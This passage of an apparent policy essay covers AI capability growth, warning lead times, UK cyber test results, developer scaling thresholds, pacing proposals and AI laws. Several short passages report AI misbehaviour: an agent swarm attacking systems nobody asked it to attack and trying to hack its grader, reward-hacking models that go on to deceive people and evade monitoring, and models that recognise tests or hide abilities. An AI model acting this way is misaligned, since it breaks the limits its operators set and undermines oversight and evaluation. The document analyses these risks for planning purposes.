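The rule is only a shortcut. If the danger arrives within the lead time, a preparation that begins today won't be finished either, though half-finished work may help. Starting today instead of next year protects people during the year when the earlier project would be ready and the later one wouldn't. The loss from a catastrophe may also be a thousand times the cost of preparing, in which case a 0.1% chance is enough to justify starting. Almost any preparation would meet that standard, so planners with limited budgets also have to compare how much harm each one prevents for its cost.

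### How little warning fast growth leaves

Eighteen months allows five doublings at the current pace, but only between two and three at the older pace of one every seven months. The table shows how many times more capable the dangerous models will be than those that exist when work has to begin.

| Lead time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
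| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 35 times | 5.9 times |

Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete month-long tasks (167 hours of work) with a 50% success rate. At the current pace, a three-year preparation would have to begin when the time horizon was ten minutes. Frontier models passed that point between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when few people would have seen their abilities as a sign of danger. With a doubling time of 14 months, the same preparation could wait until the horizon reached 28 hours, about where the best public models are now.

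### Seven months from a weak network to a hardened one

Cyberattack tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute provide a real example of short warning. The institute builds simulated company networks and checks whether frontier models can take them over without human help. One small, weakly defended network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

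The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs in mid-November, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

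The institute's trend estimates gave little reason to expect such a change within seven months. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At those rates, task length would grow 1.8-fold or 2.8-fold in seven months. That seems too small to take models from occasional success against a weak network to reliable success against a hardened one. Either hacking ability grew faster than the trend, or the two networks were closer in difficulty than they looked.

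Success rates gave no gradual warning that models would solve Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Counting completed steps would be more useful for planning than success rates. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview later averaged 22, so progress was visible before any model finished.

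The tests don't show that anyone with the public model could break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top tier.

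A good test takes time to build. The institute began its harder networks after April, so a network that took five months to build could not have been ready before September. By early August, OpenAI had already found critical hacking abilities in Astra and delayed its release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company also gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. OpenAI had published its plan for models with such abilities 32 months earlier, in December 2023. Writing a plan that early takes very little work, and it spares a company from inventing one during a release.

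A delayed release helps defenders only until other developers catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's 2025 cyber tests. The institute has since measured a narrower gap, though it doesn't know whether open models will match the frontier's most recent jumps in ability. If they do, defenders who wait for a frontier developer to report a new ability may have only about half a year before attackers can use it freely.

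### If the danger is greatest before growth slows

In his case for AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) by 2030, Benjamin Todd argues that developers can keep increasing compute, spending and research staff at the present rate until about the end of the decade, but not for much longer. He concludes that models will either reach the most important levels of capability in the next few years or approach them much more slowly afterwards. On this view, most of the risk falls in the years before the slowdown.

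This effect could be strong. Suppose the dangerous level will be reached within the next 20 doublings, with equal probability in each. Suppose also that growth continues at one doubling every 3.6 months through 2029 and then slows to one every 15 months, the rate calculated earlier for compute that grows 1.4-fold a year. The three years from 2027 to 2029 would then contain ten doublings and half of the total risk, and the next ten years would contain eight doublings and 40% of it.

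If those three years pass without danger, planners can relax somewhat, but only if growth has really slowed:

| Situation | Chance of danger per doubling | Doublings a year | Chance of danger per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 3.3 | 17% |
| 2030, growth has slowed | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| 2030, growth hasn't slowed | 10% | 3.3 | 33% |

The chance per doubling rises because, after ten harmless doublings, the dangerous level can only be in one of the ten that remain. Quiet years are more reassuring if the dangerous level may not exist at all. If the chance that it doesn't exist is 50% at the start, the yearly risk is 8% in 2027. By 2030, the risk falls below 3% if growth has slowed but rises to 11% if it hasn't. Three quiet years without a slowdown should therefore make a planner more worried about the next year.

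The argument also affects which preparations are most urgent. In the main example, a one-year project will be ready in time in 83% of cases if it starts now and in 50% if it starts two years from now. For a three-year project, the figures are 50% and 42%. The delay lowers the short project's chance of being ready by 33 percentage points and the long project's by only 8, because most of the delay to the long project's completion falls after growth slows in 2030. If growth doesn't slow then, the long project's chance also drops by 33 points.

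How much weight this argument deserves depends on what drives progress. A limit on chips or money would slow progress much less if algorithms now account for most of the gains, as Kaplan's figures suggest, or if automated research becomes the main driver. Any slowdown might also come two or three years after a cut in compute. Slower growth at the frontier wouldn't stop existing capabilities from spreading, so the risk of misuse could keep rising after the risk from new capabilities had fallen.

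### The evidence dilemma and the case for waiting

Starting early means acting on weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

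Some AI companies have already had to act without conclusive evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is an example of the lead-time rule. The safeguards were a small burden compared with the possible harm, so the companies didn't need to show that the danger was likely.

The best reason to wait is that planners should know much more about the growth rate after another year of data. By then, the current pace and the older one would lead to time horizons that differ threefold, which is more than most of the errors in METR's method. But if growth turns out to be fast, time horizons will have doubled 3.3 times during that year. Waiting is therefore sensible for a project that takes six months, but much riskier for one that takes three years.

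Work done later may also take less time, because AI helps with it. Suppose a job would take three years at today's speed, and AI doubles the speed of work every year. A team that starts now finishes in about 19 months, and a team that starts a year later finishes five months after the first, rather than twelve. There are signs of this speedup in software security, where Linux developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. AI is much less likely to shorten a parliamentary process or the construction of a secure building.

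Someone has to collect the information, though, and METR's developer trials show that this can become harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies start recording several things now, including how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided and what AI systems have permission to do. Headcount and compute are fairly easy to track, but finding out how often human reviewers miss AI errors takes far more work. Without records from before a change, nobody can measure its size afterwards, so even people who prefer to wait have a reason to start measuring immediately.

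Early rules can also lock in a poor criterion. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but developers can now also improve a model by using more compute when it answers. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026. But waiting can lead to bad rules too. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress may push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, though they think it could also prompt useful reforms.

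One way around this is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take a certain step, such as tightening security, if its models reach a certain capability. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can support the same commitment, because it requires little if the capability never appears. But someone has to know when a model has reached the capability. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not on track for this role and offered grants lasting six months to two years to improve them. Two years is almost seven doublings at the current pace, so tests designed for today's models could be far too easy by the time they are finished.

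### False alarms

Anyone who acts on a 5% chance that a danger will arrive by a given date should expect it not to arrive by then 19 times out of 20. If the warnings sounded like confident predictions, people may ignore the next one. This is a serious problem for groups that now expect decisive events in 2027. They can reduce it by stating probabilities and asking for measures that are useful even if nothing happens.

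A warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, shows how hard it is to judge an alarm quickly. In June 2026 the alliance said that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyber defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three months later, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), so the warning could have looked like a false alarm.

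On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, but cheap open models let them work faster and at larger scale. The alliance was therefore right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, though AI has not yet transformed cyberattacks. Organizations that spent the summer fixing old weaknesses would have benefited either way.

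### Resilience instead of prediction

Some people want society to be able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its date and exact form, so that it doesn't have to rely on forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe measures that prevent attacks, limit the damage, restore normal services or reduce vulnerability to the next shock. For biological attacks, these include screening orders for synthetic DNA, networks that detect outbreaks early and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. For cyberattacks, they include dividing networks into separate parts and keeping backups offline.

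This approach works well when it is unclear what the danger will look like, but it doesn't solve the problem of lead times. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. If electrical transformers still take two years to arrive, as they could in 2024, a utility would have to order spares now to have them by then. A utility that waited for an attack before ordering could go two years without them.

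There is also little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. They are probably most useful against frequent, limited attacks, because defenders can learn from each one. A single catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, might leave nobody able to recover. Resilience reduces the need for accurate forecasts, but it does not replace efforts to prevent the worst outcomes.

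### Measures for fast and slow growth

Since nobody can rule out either fast or slow growth, the safest measures to begin with are those that make sense under both:

| Measure | If growth stays fast | If growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known software weaknesses and keeping offline backups | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Tracking how much AI research AI does | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| DNA screening, outbreak detection and medical stockpiles | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
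| Staff and legal powers for responding to a new capability within days | Worthwhile | Probably more than needed |
| Detailed technical standards for current types of model | Out of date when they take effect | Worthwhile |
| Waiting for conclusive studies before acting | Probably too late | Often reasonable |

The measures in the first three rows protect against harm that people can cause without AI, or provide information planners will need however fast AI capability grows. Their value therefore depends little on the growth rate, though fast growth makes them more urgent.

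The case for emergency staff and powers depends much more on fast growth. If a frontier model's new ability reaches open models within six months, governments and companies need people who can act before an ordinary review would finish. If growth slows to a doubling every 14 months, the usual procedures will often be quick enough, and permanent emergency powers can be abused.

If experts need three years to agree on a technical standard, frontier models will be about six times as capable by then under slow growth and a thousand times as capable at the current pace. A standard based on the details of today's models could work well under slow growth but would probably be useless at the current pace. Standards that specify a result, such as how hard a model must be to steal, should last longer.

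Lead times can also differ within a single measure, such as protection against model theft. Bengio and colleagues say that AI companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would likely take years. At the current pace, the slower improvements may come too late for the first dangerous models, but they would still protect later ones. Waiting to see how fast AI grows before starting on them would delay that protection.

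## Thresholds, laws and proposals to control the pace

Under some plans, duties begin when AI progress reaches a certain speed or models reach a certain level, rather than on a chosen date. Others would limit the speed of progress.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, contains the most explicit trigger tied to the growth rate. Under the version of July 8, Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two things:

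- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in one year, and making researchers twice as productive wouldn't be enough.

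### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, and the private version put it only just below. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

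In its November filing for the share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

They may partly be reading the policy differently. Cotra compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's estimate of a doubling meets that test. But the policy also requires double the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect. If that means the rate without AI, METR's central figures fall short, because they imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. However, the policy only requires Anthropic to expect a doubling, so a company that thinks it may imminently reach one arguably meets the threshold already.

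Clearer wording wouldn't settle whether the threshold has been met, because even a threshold of exactly 2 falls in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Under the policy, a plausible case that AI caused the doubling is enough, but Anthropic must determine that the doubling has happened or is coming. If a plausible case for the doubling were also enough, the company would have had to act in the summer.

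### What happens after the threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to do more ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats. It also promises outside review when a risk report covers models past the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic must then show a nearly complete version to a reviewer with no financial interest in the company, and it asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

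The policy recommends stronger protections for the whole industry. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither malicious insiders nor even the most capable governments could steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay development until it has a strong argument of this kind. It is hard to be clearly ahead while OpenAI's best model is about level with Anthropic's.

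Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise because if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. The policy has had five versions since then, so its threshold could change again before anyone agrees that Anthropic has crossed it.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy also set an earlier warning level, at the point where AI could fully automate entry-level research work. The current version only suggests that earlier thresholds may be sensible. An earlier trigger would give the company more time to finish its security work before the pace of progress doubled.

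OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds in their 2025 frameworks:

| Developer | Acceleration that crosses the threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Outside review, more monitoring and security work |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
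| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security against theft |

OpenAI's consequence is the strictest, but it could come very late. If OpenAI took six months to confirm that progress was five times as fast as in 2024, its models would already have gained two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. A superhuman research agent would also cross OpenAI's threshold, possibly sooner. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't easily tell when the company has crossed its threshold.

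### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes a limit on how capable models become rather than on how fast they improve. Developers would agree on a limit defined by pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

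*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction that major new capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the company's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, compared with 0.022 a year before then. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, whereas reaching 0.70 at the earlier rate would take almost a year and a half. If developers want a limit at 0.70, they have very little time to agree on one.

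Limits based on loss have a big advantage over limits based on training compute, because loss also falls when developers find better algorithms or data. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

But Kaplan objects that a loss limit would miss everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

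A loss limit could also make training riskier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's worry that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model trained this way learns whatever earns a high score, including cheating if the grader misses it. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring.

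Developers could manipulate the number too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never predicts the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

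The difficulty of comparing companies is easier to fix. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a common limit than they are. Developers could instead measure loss per character on the same text. In reply to this objection, OpenAI employees said that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that researchers could keep finding better algorithms without using them in a larger pretraining run, and that a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. But they support the proposal because it would slow progress for a while and give developers a standard to improve.

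### How each measure can miss growth

Kaplan wants to judge models by several measures, including their capability after all training and their tendency to evade monitoring. Anthropic's September measures also cover AI's share of the research and the company's use of compute. Each measure has a different blind spot:

| Measure | Growth it could miss |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms and data |
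| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning and longer thinking |
| Scores on capability tests | Abilities that the tests don't cover or that a model hides |
| Share of research done by AI | Progress from more chips, more staff or a few important human ideas |
| Compute used for research | Methods that learn more from each experiment |
| Acceleration caused by AI | Fast growth that is steady or has another cause |

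The last row shows a weakness in Anthropic's threshold. If more chips doubled the rate of progress, the company would not cross the threshold, even though the models would become dangerous just as soon. It also would not cross the threshold if progress stayed at a constant rate that was already too fast for safety work to keep up with.

Using several measures makes growth harder to miss, but only if any one of them can trigger action. If a rule had required all of them to show growth, o3 would not have triggered it, because its loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Acting on any one measure would cause more false alarms, so the first response should be modest, such as an outside review.

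### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

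He wants three steps instead of a halt to training. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors.

His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that fully automates its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

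Anthropic is testing a limit on its own pace of development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

The 14-day wait will hardly slow progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model. METR's experiment allows a rough estimate of the loss. If a new model makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as the old one, they lose about 6 days of work during a 14-day wait and 40 during a 90-day wait. If a new frontier model came out every three months, the 14-day wait would slow their work by about 7%, while the 90-day wait would keep them a generation behind almost all the time.

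Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Even six generations would add up to only 12 weeks of waiting. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car rather than slow down a little.

### How slowly laws take effect

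In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that AI could be completely transformed in the several years Congress may need to act. States have acted faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

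No federal law yet limits the pace of AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The table shows how much time horizons would grow during some of these delays:

| Delay | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
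|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from signing to taking effect | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models | Almost 4 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| RAISE Act, from signing to taking effect | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Illinois law, from signing to the first audits | About 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

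These delays don't include the time it takes to write and pass a law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028. By then, time horizons would be about 100 times as long as they are today if they kept growing at the current pace, or 11 times as long at the older, slower pace.

A long delay does less harm when a law sets a general duty, such as reporting incidents quickly, which developers can do however capable their models are. An annual audit is more likely to miss a dangerous change, because time horizons could grow tenfold between audits. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, but time horizons could still grow up to threefold between reports.

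Legal definitions can also become outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that level, according to Kaplan's figures. Penalties may also be too small to change what a large developer does. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

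### Deliberate slowdown as a limit on growth

A deliberate slowdown could limit AI growth before chips, money or data run short. Unlike a chip shortage, it can end as soon as a government or company reverses its decision. If it ends, the time gained depends on whether developers had slowed their research or had only stopped building stronger models.

The table compares two hypothetical one-year limits. One stops developers from building stronger models but lets research continue at full speed. The other halves the speed of research. Without either limit, capability doubles every 3.6 months.

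| Months from the start | Doublings with no limit | Limit on models | Research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, when the limit ends | 3.3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 4.2 | Up to 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 6.7 | Up to 6.7 | 5.0 |

The limit on models gives society more time during the first year, but developers might catch up within months after it ends. Slower research causes a lasting delay of six months. Zach Stein-Perlman therefore prefers limiting the compute that developers use for research, as he writes in a reply to Davidmanheim. Larsen and colleagues point out that such limits have a similar weakness, because a company could quickly move its chips back to research when the limit ended.

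Competition makes a voluntary slowdown difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied, so either could fall behind by pausing alone. Six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic also needs steep revenue growth to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. Companies could avoid losing ground by slowing down together, but Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

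Another problem with letting the industry set its own pace is that a common limit could help the leading companies keep their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Someone other than the leading companies should therefore decide where to set the limit.

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's message as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

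Inspectors can verify chips more easily than algorithmic research. They can count chips and measure a data center's electricity use, but they have to look inside the company to see whether the chips are being used to serve customers or test new algorithms. Embedded evaluators could check this, though METR's redacted assessment shows that little of the evidence may reach the public.

China could undo a slowdown that only American companies joined. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep their present pace while American developers halve theirs, China would catch up after 16 months. It might take longer, since developers who are behind learn partly from the leaders and China has far fewer chips. But stolen algorithms could close the gap much sooner, so better security has to come before a long slowdown. An agreement with China would help more, but Trump has rejected calls to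 work with it on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The main argument against slowing down is that it would delay benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a year's delay could mean many more deaths. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models during a slowdown at the frontier, though, and the delay would do less harm if they still had a lot to gain from those models.

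A pause would also help only if researchers used the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

It is harder to say when faster development should resume. Under one popular plan, a company could deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that it was safe. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous models anyway. The plan could also take effect too late, because a company can cause harm before deployment,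 for instance by letting someone steal its algorithms.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a complete pause would probably be a blunder, because development could resume later under worse conditions. He prefers adjusting the speed to how well society is coping, but says there is no agreement on what this would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it eventually, perhaps after a serious incident, and to use a flawed method if no better one is ready. A slowdown takes time to prepare, and governments and companies can write the rules and test ways of verifying compliance before they decide whether to use it.
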